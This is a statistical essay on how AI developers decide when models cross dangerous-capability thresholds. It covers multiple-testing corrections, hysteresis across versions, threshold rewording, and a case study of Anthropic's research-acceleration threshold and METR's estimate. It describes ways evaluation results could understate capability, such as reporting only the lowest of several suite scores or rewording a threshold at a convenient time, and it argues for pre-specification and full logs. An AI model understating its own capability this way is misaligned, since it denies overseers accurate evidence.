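Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of declarations that are false alarms. The developer finds the largest $i$ for which

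$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i\,\alpha}{m}$$

and declares for that check and every one with a smaller p-value. Suppose ten suites give p-values of 0.001, 0.0053, 0.014, 0.019 and 0.045, and five above 0.1.

| Method | Limits, from the smallest p-value up | Declarations |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 for all | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 0.005 for all | 1 |
| Holm | 0.005, 0.0056, 0.0063, … | 2 |
| Benjamini and Hochberg | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025, … | 4 |

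Limiting the false discovery rate suits someone who acts on many findings and can tolerate a few wrong ones, such as a geneticist, but it helps an AI developer less. If a model has reached no threshold, every declaration is a false alarm, and the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate. If it has reached exactly one and the other p-values are large, the p-value for that threshold must be at most $\alpha/m$, as under Bonferroni. The method becomes more lenient only when the model has reached several thresholds at once.

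When thresholds are ordered, like OpenAI's High and Critical levels, the developer doesn't have to split the 5%. The FDA describes a *fixed-sequence* method, which here would mean testing the lower level first and testing the next only after declaring the lower one reached. Each test can use the full 5%, because the developer can't raise a false alarm at any level without first raising one at the lowest level the model hasn't reached.

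Holm's method and Benjamini and Hochberg's both need all the p-values at once, but a developer has to decide about this release before it has results for the next. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, review methods for this situation. The simplest, *alpha-spending*, divides a fixed budget over an endless series of checks:

$$\alpha_t=\alpha\gamma_t,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t=1.$$

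This controls the familywise error rate even when the number of checks isn't known in advance, but it leaves very little of the error budget for later checks. If $\gamma_t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, the first check is allowed a 3% chance of a false positive, and the developer declares the level reached at 17 or more passes out of 20. From the eighth check on, the developer needs a perfect score, and from the 29th, near the end of the third release, even a perfect score isn't enough. In a simulation of 1,000 tests by Robertson and colleagues, alpha-spending found fewer than a fifth of the real effects, however common they were.

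*Alpha-investing* lets the developer earn some of the budget back. If $W(t)$ is the budget left after check $t$,

$$W(t)=W(t-1)-\phi_t+R_t\psi_t,$$

where $\phi_t$ is the price of the check, $\psi_t$ is the reward for a declaration, and $R_t$ is 1 if the developer declares and 0 if it doesn't. A refinement called LORD++ limits the false discovery rate in this way. It found far more real effects than alpha-spending in the same simulation, except when real effects were very rare. But a developer that has gone several releases without a declaration would have to demand ever stronger evidence for its first, just as its models were approaching the threshold.

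LORD++'s guarantee also assumes that the checks are independent, which they won't be if the developer runs the same tasks on one model after another. A rule based on e-values doesn't need that assumption. With $m$ checks, the developer finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$ largest e-values are all at least $m/(\alpha k)$, and declares that the capability level was reached in those $k$ checks. With ten checks and a 5% limit ($\alpha = 0.05$), a single declaration requires an e-value of at least 200, while two declarations require at least 100 each.

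In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of correction to AI systems that search for patterns in other models' behaviour. Without it, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the search method. The correction reduced this to around the 10% target, but also reduced the number of real patterns found by 36% on average.

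### Correcting for misses instead

All of these methods limit false alarms but allow more misses. That suits a drug regulator trying to keep useless drugs off the market, but at a safety threshold a miss is usually more harmful than a false alarm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore favor lenient corrections in studies of how much AI helps people do harm, because a strict one "can hide real risks". They recommend publishing both the raw and the corrected p-values.

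A developer can also apply the correction to misses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) did this in a search for new types of behaviour in a sample of $N$ simulated outputs. The study set a maximum number of types in advance, $M$, and assumed that its audit would catch any type that appeared at least 10 times. It then found the smallest frequency $\theta$ for which

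$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(N,\theta)<10]\le\frac{0.05}{M}.$$

The chance of missing any type at least that common is then at most 5% in total.

On the 20-task suite, correcting for misses moves the passing score in the opposite direction.

| Error the developer caps at 5% | Passes needed, one check | Passes needed, 60 checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, true score just short of 60% | 17 | 19 |
| Misses, true score 80% | 13 | 10 |

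So "correcting for 60 checks" could mean requiring 19 passes or 10, and a developer that announces a correction should say which type of error it limits. Ten passes is a very low bar, and a model with a true score of 50% clears it 59% of the time.

Minimising expected loss is a better guide than either cap. Suppose the models have 6 of the 60 capabilities, with true scores of 80%, and are just below the threshold on the other 54. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 9, a passing score of 19 gives an expected total loss of about 50 units, a score of 17 gives about 33, and a score of 15, the best choice, gives about 17. With 120 checks and the same share of capabilities reached, the best passing score would still be 15. The number of checks matters only if the total loss isn't just the sum of the individual losses, for example if a third false alarm in a year damages the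 developer's credibility far more than the first.

### Any check or all checks

A developer may also use several checks to decide about a single threshold. A model reaches Anthropic's research threshold if it meets either of two conditions, so each condition creates a separate chance of a false alarm. But one condition is that the model could replace the whole research staff, which requires it to do every part of the job.

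Suppose the developer tests four parts of the job, with 20 tasks each and a passing score of 17, and the results are independent.

| Rule | False alarms, all four just short of 60% | Misses, all four at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Declare if any suite passes | 6% | 12% |
| Declare only if all four pass | Almost never | 97% |

Statisticians call the any-check rule a *union-intersection test* and the all-checks rule an *intersection-union test*. To keep false alarms below 5% overall, the any-check rule needs a correction such as Holm's. Under the all-checks rule, the developer can run every check at the full 5%. A declaration is false only if the model lacks at least one part, and the developer would have to pass the model wrongly on that part:

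$$P(\text{all pass})\le P(\text{missing part passes})\le\alpha.$$

Requiring success on every measure makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect. In FDA's example, a trial with an 80% chance of success on each of two independent measures has only a 64% chance of success on both. FDA does not let companies loosen the 5% limit to compensate, because it considers each measure critical to showing that the drug works.

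A developer that wants to avoid misses should loosen each check instead. To keep the total chance of a miss below 5%, it can allow a 1.25% chance on each suite, which lowers the passing score from 17 to 12. It would then miss only 4% of models with true scores of 80% on all four suites. But if a model had a true score of 50% on one suite and was perfect on the others, the developer would raise a false alarm 25% of the time.

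### What correlation changes

A model that is good at debugging is probably good at other engineering too. When checks are positively correlated, their false alarms tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of getting at least one. For ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, that chance is 40%. By a bell-curve approximation, it falls to about 25% if the correlation between scores is 0.5, and to about 12% if it is 0.9. The Bonferroni correction does not adjust for this correlation, and *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model* shows that it becomes too strict when the correlation is high.

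Correlation also reduces misses under the all-checks rule. If the four suites always gave the same score, the developer would miss 59% rather than 97% of models with a true score of 80%. However, the four suites would then provide no more evidence than one.

Anthropic met a version of this problem with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, the model beat the best human performance on all five automated research tasks listed, including speeding up low-level code, forecasting and training a simulated four-legged robot. But Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet replace its researchers. A computer can score all five tasks, so success on them is no evidence about whether the model can choose what to study.

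The developer has to measure the correlation between versions on the score used to reach the verdict. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) compared five versions of a small model on two benchmarks. Across individual questions, the correlation between versions was 0.90. But the overall score gave both benchmarks equal weight, and the smaller one, with 1,319 questions against 14,042, accounted for 91% of the score's random variation. The correlation between overall scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated the larger benchmark's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample. A developer could therefore justify a much weaker or stronger correction by choosing a convenient measure of correlation.

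### Reporting only the score below the line

The analysis so far assumes that every result counts. A developer could instead run several test suites, prompts or versions of a model and publish only the result it likes.

This pushes scores up on public leaderboards. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Favoured companies could publish their best score and withhold the rest. This raises the published score less when the variants are similar. Yang and Chen calculate that picking the best of 27 correlated variants requires the same correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

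A developer that wants to avoid declaring that a model has reached a capability threshold would publish the model's lowest score. A model with a true score of 70% scores below the 60% line on a single suite 11% of the time. If the developer runs five independent suites, the chance that at least one score falls below the line is 45%. With ten suites, the chance is 70%.

Routine testing gives developers plenty of scores to choose from. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, mentions dangerous-capability tests on four versions of the model: two partly trained versions, the final version, and one trained only to be helpful. Acting on the highest score is cautious, but publishing only the lowest would make the model look weaker than it is.

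Reviewers who don't know how many suites a developer ran can calculate how many it would take to undermine the result, by adapting a method that Yang and Chen propose for leaderboards. The result might be, for example, a low score that the developer reports as evidence, at the 5% level, that the model is below the 60% line.

| Reported passes out of 20 | Chance of a score this low at a true score of 60% | Most suites it could have run |
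|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.1% | 2 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 31 |

If the developer ran three independent suites and reported only the lowest score, 7 passes would no longer rule out the capability at that level. A score of 5 would still rule it out under almost any plausible amount of selection.

*Pre-specification* removes most of the need for guesswork. Before testing, the developer names the suites, prompts, model versions and number of runs, the rule for combining the results, and any correction. The FDA expects drug companies to specify their analyses before they know which patients received the drug. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes host a secure register for plans too sensitive to publish.

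Full reporting also matters, because plans change and a developer may have good reasons to add a test. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, says a correction must count every comparison the analyst ran, including unreported ones. Its ranking of nine models involves 36 comparisons, and after correction for all of them, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing to, for example, three variants at a time. The equivalent for a capability threshold is a log of every run, which an outside reviewer can compare with the published results.

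### The Bayesian reply

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that the real problem is analysing each result in isolation. They recommend a hierarchical model, which pulls extreme results towards the average. The highest of ten scores is then less likely to cross a threshold by chance, so the analyst needs no separate correction.

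Let $\sigma_y$ be the standard error of each group's result and $\sigma_\theta$ the true spread between groups. In a simple case, partial pooling multiplies the usual test statistic for a difference between two groups by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_y^2/\sigma_\theta^2}}.$$

The hierarchical model's adjustment is strong when groups barely differ and weak when they differ a lot. Gelman and colleagues simulated a coaching programme in eight schools, where the true effects varied little. Separate analyses found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. A Bonferroni correction would also have reduced the 47%, but it would have done so by widening the intervals regardless of how much the schools really differed.

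The method's results depend on the assumed spread. Suppose a model averages 50% across ten suites but passes 17 of 20 tasks on the research suite, with a standard error of 11 points. The results are as follows.

| Assumed spread of true scores (standard deviation) | Estimate for the research suite | Probability of being above 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 56% | 19% |
| 10 points | 66% | 78% |
| 20 points | 77% | 96% |

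A developer with a cut-off of 10% would declare in all three cases, but one with a cut-off of 50% would not declare if it assumed a spread of 5 points. The choice of prior for the spread can therefore change the verdict. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "puts more of a burden on the model".

The model must also pool only related results. If a developer has trained a system mainly for AI research, a research score far above its chemistry score is unsurprising, and pulling the two scores toward each other could hide a real capability. It is safer to pool results from several research suites, or to predict the research score from earlier systems with similar training.

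The Bayesian approach is the best of these methods for a developer that has to judge many thresholds, because the developer can apply each threshold's cost ratio directly. Selective reporting would still bias the results, though. If the developer leaves out four high scores, the model will pull the remaining estimates towards an average that is too low.

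## Keeping declarations consistent across model versions

Developers also have to judge each new version of a model against the same threshold. When several versions are close to it, chance alone can lead a developer to declare that one has reached the capability level, decide that the next has not, and then declare that the one after that has.

Suppose six successive versions all have a true score of exactly 60%, and each attempts 20 new, independent tasks. With a passing score of 12, each version has a 59.6% chance of a declaration. Two neighbouring versions therefore get different verdicts with probability

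$$2\times0.596\times0.404\approx0.48.$$

Six versions make five neighbouring pairs, so the developer should expect to change its verdict about 2.4 times, even though the models are equally capable. Reusing the same 20 tasks reduces this only slightly, to about two changes if the tasks range evenly from easy to hard.

*Hysteresis* means requiring stronger evidence to change a standing declaration than to keep it. For example, a developer could declare at 14 or more passes, withdraw at 9 or fewer, and otherwise keep its previous verdict. Let $a$ be the chance of 14 or more passes, here 0.250, and $b$ the chance of 9 or fewer, here 0.128. In the long run, neighbouring versions get different verdicts with probability

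$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}\approx0.17,$$

which gives about 0.8 changes over six versions. This figure assumes that the developer has already used the rule for many versions. If it has no standing declaration before the first of the six, it should expect about one change after that first verdict.

### Four rules and the mistakes they invite

The table compares ways of carrying a verdict from one version to the next. "Confirmation" means running 20 new tasks before changing a verdict and changing it only if both scores support the change.

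| Rule | At least one false alarm in six versions, true score 50% | Declares at the first release, true score 70% | Average releases until it withdraws a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line at 12 | 82% | 89% | 1.3 |
| Two lines, at 14 and 9 | 30% | 61% | 2.4 |
| Two lines, at 12 and 7 | 82% | 89% | 7.6 |
| Confirmation, line at 12 | 32% | 79% | 1.8 |
| Ratchet at 12 | 82% | 89% | Never |
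| Cumulative sum | 6% | 24% | Needs a separate rule |

Using separate lines for declaring and withdrawing makes the verdict depend on history. With lines at 14 and 9, a model with 13 passes has the declaration only if its predecessor did, so two equally able models can get different safeguards. The developer would also miss 39% of models with a true score of 70% at their first release. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the developer can keep the usual line for declaring and lower only the line for withdrawing. With lines at 12 and 7, it would declare just as readily as before and change its verdict only about 0.2 times over six equally able versions, but its false alarms would last much longer.

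The cost of switching can help the developer choose the gap. Let $K$ be the one-off cost of changing the response in either direction, and $p$ the probability that the model has reached the threshold. Looking only as far as the next release, the developer should

$$\text{declare if } p>\frac{C_{FA}+K}{C_{FA}+C_M} \qquad\text{and withdraw if } p<\frac{C_{FA}-K}{C_{FA}+C_M}.$$

With a loss of 10 for a false alarm, 90 for a miss, and $K = 5$ for changing the verdict, the cut-offs are a 15% probability for declaring that a model has reached the level and 5% for withdrawing that declaration. A developer that expects a verdict to last for several releases can spread $K$ over them, which narrows the gap between the cut-offs.

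**Confirmation** guards against a lucky result on one suite, but it wastes information because it treats 12 passes and 20 passes alike. Requiring 12 passes on each of two suites gives a 6% chance of a false alarm per version and misses 21% of models at 70%. Scoring all 40 tasks together and requiring 26 passes lowers these rates to 4% and 19%. Confirmation saves tasks, however, because the developer runs the second suite only when the first would change the verdict. At a safety threshold, it is most useful before a withdrawal. It reduces the chance of wrongly withdrawing a declaration from a model at 70% from 11% to about 1%, and the safeguards stay in place while the developer runs the second suite.

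Under a **ratchet**, a developer never withdraws a declaration. This suits safeguards that are not burdensome to keep and abilities that rarely decline, but a single lucky score leads to a permanent declaration. Even if every version has a true score of 50%, a developer with a ratchet at 12 has an 82% chance of declaring within six versions. A developer might also be slower to issue a declaration, knowing it can never take it back.

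Anthropic comes close to a ratchet for known chemical and biological weapons. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company says it is hard to be fully confident whether the model crosses the threshold for this ability. But the model is generally more capable than earlier ones that Anthropic "conservatively treated" as having the ability, so it gets the same protections. Anthropic also says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant safeguards are already in place. This is sensible as long as the safeguards don't depend on how far past the threshold the model is.

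**Cumulative-sum detection** adds up small excesses that would be unremarkable one at a time. Page (1954) introduced it in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* for monitoring factory output. If version $t$ passes $x_t$ tasks, the running sum is

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k),$$

and the developer declares when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$. The reference value $k$ is roughly halfway between the scores it wants to tell apart. For true scores of 50% and 70%, which average 10 and 14 passes, $k$ is 12. The table uses $h=4$ and starts from zero.

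| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes out of 20 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Running sum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The developer declares at the sixth version, although no single version passed 14 tasks. Together, the versions passed 76 of 120 tasks, which is strong evidence against a true score of 50% but only weak evidence of one above 60%. The sum can't fall below zero. Otherwise, a series of weak early models would build up a deficit that delayed detection of a strong one.

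This method detects slow growth well but is poor at catching jumps. If the true score suddenly rises to 70%, the developer takes about 2.5 releases on average to declare, so it should also keep an ordinary passing score for single versions. The developer also needs new tasks for each release. If one task in a reused suite is too easy, it adds the same undeserved pass to the sum every time, and four such passes are enough for a declaration.

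### When a successor may count as less capable

Suppose a model passed 15 of 20 tasks and its successor passes 11 of another 20. The standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, so the 20-point drop is only 1.4 standard errors. Past experience also matters, because successors are usually better. If the developer expected an improvement of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 8, the probability that the successor is weaker at all rises from 27% before the test to 54% after it.

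On CoBench, Anthropic's test of diagnosing internal research problems, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the later Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. If Anthropic had set the threshold at 52%, it would have declared that the older model had reached the capability level, then withdrawn the declaration when the newer one scored below the threshold.

Noise could easily produce this gap. If each model made one attempt at each of 200 independent problems, the standard error of the difference would be 5 points, which is larger than the 4.5-point gap. The test would need about 940 such problems for each model to make the gap statistically significant. Using the same problems for both models would reduce that number, but probably not to the size of a typical internal suite.

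Changes to testing software can also produce gaps of this size. Anthropic updated the software for a multiple-choice virology test and reported both sets of scores. Claude Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, and Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one. The company did not consider these differences meaningful.

Specialisation could also explain the reversal, since Mythos 5 might be worse at diagnosing research problems and better at other things. Anthropic found it modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests, which is some evidence against a general decline. The filtering that Mowshowitz describes doesn't explain the reversal, because removing problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose should have lowered its score relative to Mythos 5's.

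A real drop in research ability is possible, since retraining can cause one, but the evidence for it is too weak to justify withdrawing a declaration. Before withdrawing one, the developer should run both models on the same new tasks, with the same tools and budget, and look at the tasks on which they differ. If the successor fails four tasks that the older model passed and passes none that the older model failed, the chance of a result that lopsided between equally able models is 1 in 16. The developer should also check whether better prompts or a little extra training restore the missing ability, since a thief or an employee could do the same.

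A developer can make a mistake by applying an earlier model's favourable verdict to a new model. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5 and relied partly on this judgment when assessing Opus 5's risks. But a model can be no better overall and still be much better at the one skill that matters for a threshold. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic compared each new model with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment, not simply with its immediate predecessor, so that small gains would not accumulate unnoticed.

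### One model or the whole line

A declaration about one model should stay with that model even if the company releases a weaker successor, because the company still has the older model and someone could steal it. OpenAI can therefore apply its High safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra and not to the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol without being inconsistent. If OpenAI retired Astra, it would still need to protect any copies it kept.

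A declaration can cover what a developer is able to do with all its models together, so releasing a weaker model is no reason to withdraw the declaration. Anthropic's current research threshold partly calls for this kind of declaration, because one of its conditions is a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic has nevertheless continued to report whether individual models cross this threshold. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not, because the model was not close to replacing the research staff and the company had not observed a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The second reason depends on the company's pace, which would have been the same if Anthropic had been releasing a much smaller model that day. If the pace had doubled, then by the same reasoning Anthropic would have had to say that even the small model crossed the threshold.

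Separate verdicts would be clearer. System cards could state whether a particular model can replace the staff, and the risk reports, which cover all the company's models, could state whether progress has accelerated. The first verdict would determine how closely to guard a model, and the second would determine company-wide measures such as central logs of AI development. A release between two risk reports would then change the company-wide verdict only if the new model provided evidence about the pace of progress.

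### How other fields withdraw a label

The International Union for Conservation of Nature maintains the Red List of threatened species. Under its rules, assessors must move a species to a higher threat category without delay, but can move it to a lower one only after it has not met the higher category's criteria for at least five years. They can correct a mistaken original classification immediately.

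Waiting to remove protection can mean that a recovered species keeps attracting money that another species needs more. But removing protection too early could contribute to an extinction, which nobody can reverse, so the asymmetry makes sense.

The exception for mistakes is useful for AI too. A released model's weights don't change, so a lower verdict on the same model normally means the first one was wrong. Google DeepMind's revised verdict on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was such a correction, and making the company wait for several more releases would have served no purpose. A lower verdict on a successor, however, is a new finding that could be a fluke, so it warrants a waiting period or a second test.

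The National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates American business cycles waits before announcing a downturn or a recovery. It announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007, and in September 2010 that the recession had ended in June 2009. Waiting lets it use revised data and avoid announcing turning points that later disappear. The delays do little direct harm, because governments and central banks don't need the committee's permission to act. The Federal Reserve, for example, had started cutting interest rates in September 2007.

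An AI developer whose safeguards depend on a declaration can't wait that long. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold during a 12-month wait. A developer could still use the committee's approach for a historical question, such as the month in which progress accelerated, if its safeguards were already in place. The Red List's five years would also be far too long for withdrawals, since a developer might release a dozen models in that time. Requiring two consecutive low results from new suites, at least one risk report apart, would be more practical.

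### Changing the threshold itself

A verdict can also change because the developer rewrites the threshold. The table follows Anthropic's research threshold through its policy.

| Version | In force from | When Anthropic would consider the threshold met |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Lower level: AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper level: AI can dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling |
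| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Models could replace the whole research staff, or progress is twice as fast as expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen without such help |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the entry-level researcher as a threshold and described what a single model could do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) referred to "our models" and to the actual or expected pace of progress. It called that update's changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that some changes to this threshold were substantive. The threshold had also required that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration. The July version requires that this "seems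 likely", which is harder to satisfy.

The wording of a capability threshold can determine whether an AI system is judged to have reached it. Two hypothetical situations illustrate this. In both, the models can't yet replace the staff, and AI is plausibly responsible for any speed-up. Paces are relative to the 2018–2024 average, and the example assumes that the actual pace shows what the best model makes possible.

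| | Research is getting harder | Research was already speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest sustained pace without AI's help | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pace expected now without AI's help | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Actual pace | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Version 3.0 | Not met | Met |
| Version 3.1 | Met | Not met |
| Version 3.4 | Not met | Not met |

Anthropic explains the July change with a case like the one in the first column. If AI is only making up for a slowdown, there may be a good argument that the trend will continue at its present rate. The company wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next.

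It is reasonable to allow revisions, because developers write thresholds before they have seen the systems in question and may notice a flaw only when they try to apply the wording. An outdated threshold can also waste effort on a harmless ability. In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a certain level of autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the ability did not require them. Keeping the old rule for the sake of consistency would have added little safety.

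The case against rewording a threshold is that it is supposed to bind the developer when a declaration becomes inconvenient, which is also when the developer will find the best reasons to reword it. Anthropic replaced the entry-level threshold in the same month that it said it expected models to cross that threshold in the near future. Version 3.1 took effect five days before the system card for Mythos Preview. Version 3.4 took effect a week before July 15, the cutoff date for the company's models covered in the August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

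The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons changed at a similarly awkward time. Until May 26, 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic then narrowed it to models that can stand in for scarce human experts, but also lowered the required scale of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it. Claude Mythos 5 followed in June, and Anthropic judged it below the new threshold. The company warned that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This warning is close to the old wording, though the old threshold also required the potential for greater harm.

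None of this establishes that Anthropic changed its thresholds to avoid declarations. In November it declared the research threshold met under the July wording, the most demanding version of the condition on pace. But outsiders can't tell from the new text whether a change was made to fix a mistake or to avoid a declaration. The company's procedure doesn't settle this either. Anthropic's board must approve changes, in consultation with a separate trust that helps oversee the company, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

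A developer could also apply hysteresis to the wording of its thresholds. A change that makes a threshold easier to meet would take effect immediately, while one that makes it harder to meet would apply only after the next risk report. Until then, the developer would judge its models under both versions and publish both verdicts. The revision would arouse little suspicion if the verdicts agreed, but if they differed, the developer would have to keep the old safeguards during the delay and defend the new wording to people who knew how it changed the verdict.

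The timing of reviews could help too. In March 2025, Anthropic committed to reconsidering its thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of required safeguards. By then, the company already has the stronger protections in place and has less to gain from rewording the threshold that triggered them. It still has a reason to weaken the next threshold, so the delay should apply to that one as well.

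## A case from 2026: has the pace of AI progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic soon had to apply the July wording to a close case. A doubling in the pace of AI progress is one way to meet the company's research threshold, and in the second half of 2026 every serious estimate put the pace close to double. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the documents in which Anthropic changed its position. The table also includes METR's two reports.

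| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's risk report, on its models up to July 15 | Not met, because progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | Anthropic's securities filing | The company might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment to the filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
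| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | Plausibly crossed by July 15 |
| November 5 | METR's own assessment | Progress about twice as fast as before |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the filing | Met, because of the progress Anthropic expects |

### The August determination

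According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. The company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

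Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and its verdict was correct under a point-estimate rule. But no one can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader of the public report could reasonably have pictured a figure of 1.4, which would call for a different response at most cost ratios.

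METR thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed the threshold. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. These positions are compatible, because someone who leans against a claim could give it a probability of 40% or 2%. METR had found the same ambiguity in Anthropic's February staff survey.

If the models had crossed the threshold by July 15, the miss lasted almost four months. It probably did less harm than a miss of that length usually would, because a declaration would have required outside review, among other things, and METR was already examining the company's private data for much of that time.

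### How METR estimated the pace

METR's assessment took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around 15 interviews with Anthropic's employees. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR says it received data including training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to.

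The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index built from many benchmarks. METR plotted the models' scores against time, fitted one slope from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the period since, and divided the second slope by the first. For an unreleased model, the day most employees got access to it was a useful substitute for a release date.

Brinsa gives the speedup as a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9, Anthropic made almost two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Working from METR's graph, dprkay puts the slope after October 2025 at about 29 index points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year before then.

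The newer unreleased models kept moving away from the old trend line, which counts against the view that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz notes that someone could argue for that view using only the public models. Adding the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card.

METR's overall conclusion was broader than the benchmark result. Most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. The team said that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

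Outsiders can check only part of the basis for that conclusion. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered forecasts for future models and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. In Brinsa's account, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

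### Applying the three rules

For now, we take METR's main benchmark estimate at face value and assume that the only question is whether the pace of progress has doubled.

Under the point-estimate rule, Anthropic does not declare a doubling, because the estimate of 1.9 is below 2. Under a confidence-bound rule, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out. Anthropic would then declare a doubling only if the rule's default is to declare one unless the evidence rules it out. Using one-sided 95% bounds, which would be roughly 1.6 and 2.6, gives the same result.

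The Bayesian rule needs a probability. Ratios such as this one usually have more room to be too low than too high, so a *log-normal* curve, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the ratio, is a reasonable choice. Put its centre at 1.9. Since 2 is above the centre, the part of the interval that matters is the upper part, from 1.9 to 2.8, which covers 1.96 standard deviations. Then

$$P(\text{pace}\ge2)\approx1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(2/1.9)}{\ln(2.8/1.9)/1.96}\right)=1-\Phi(0.26)\approx0.40.$$

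A developer should declare at 40% if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Rule | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 1.9 against 2 | Don't declare |
| Lower bound | 1.5 against 2 | Don't declare |
| Upper bound | 2.8 against 2 | Declare |
| Bayesian, cost ratio 1 | 40% against 50% | Don't declare |
| Bayesian, cost ratio 9 | 40% against 10% | Declare |

The 40% is a rough estimate. Spreading the curve evenly on both sides of 1.9, to match the full width of the interval, gives 37%. Centring it on the interval's logarithmic midpoint, 2.05, gives 56%. If a developer considers the two errors equally bad, its verdict depends on which curve it uses. If it considers missing a doubling nine times as bad as wrongly declaring one, all three curves lead to a declaration.

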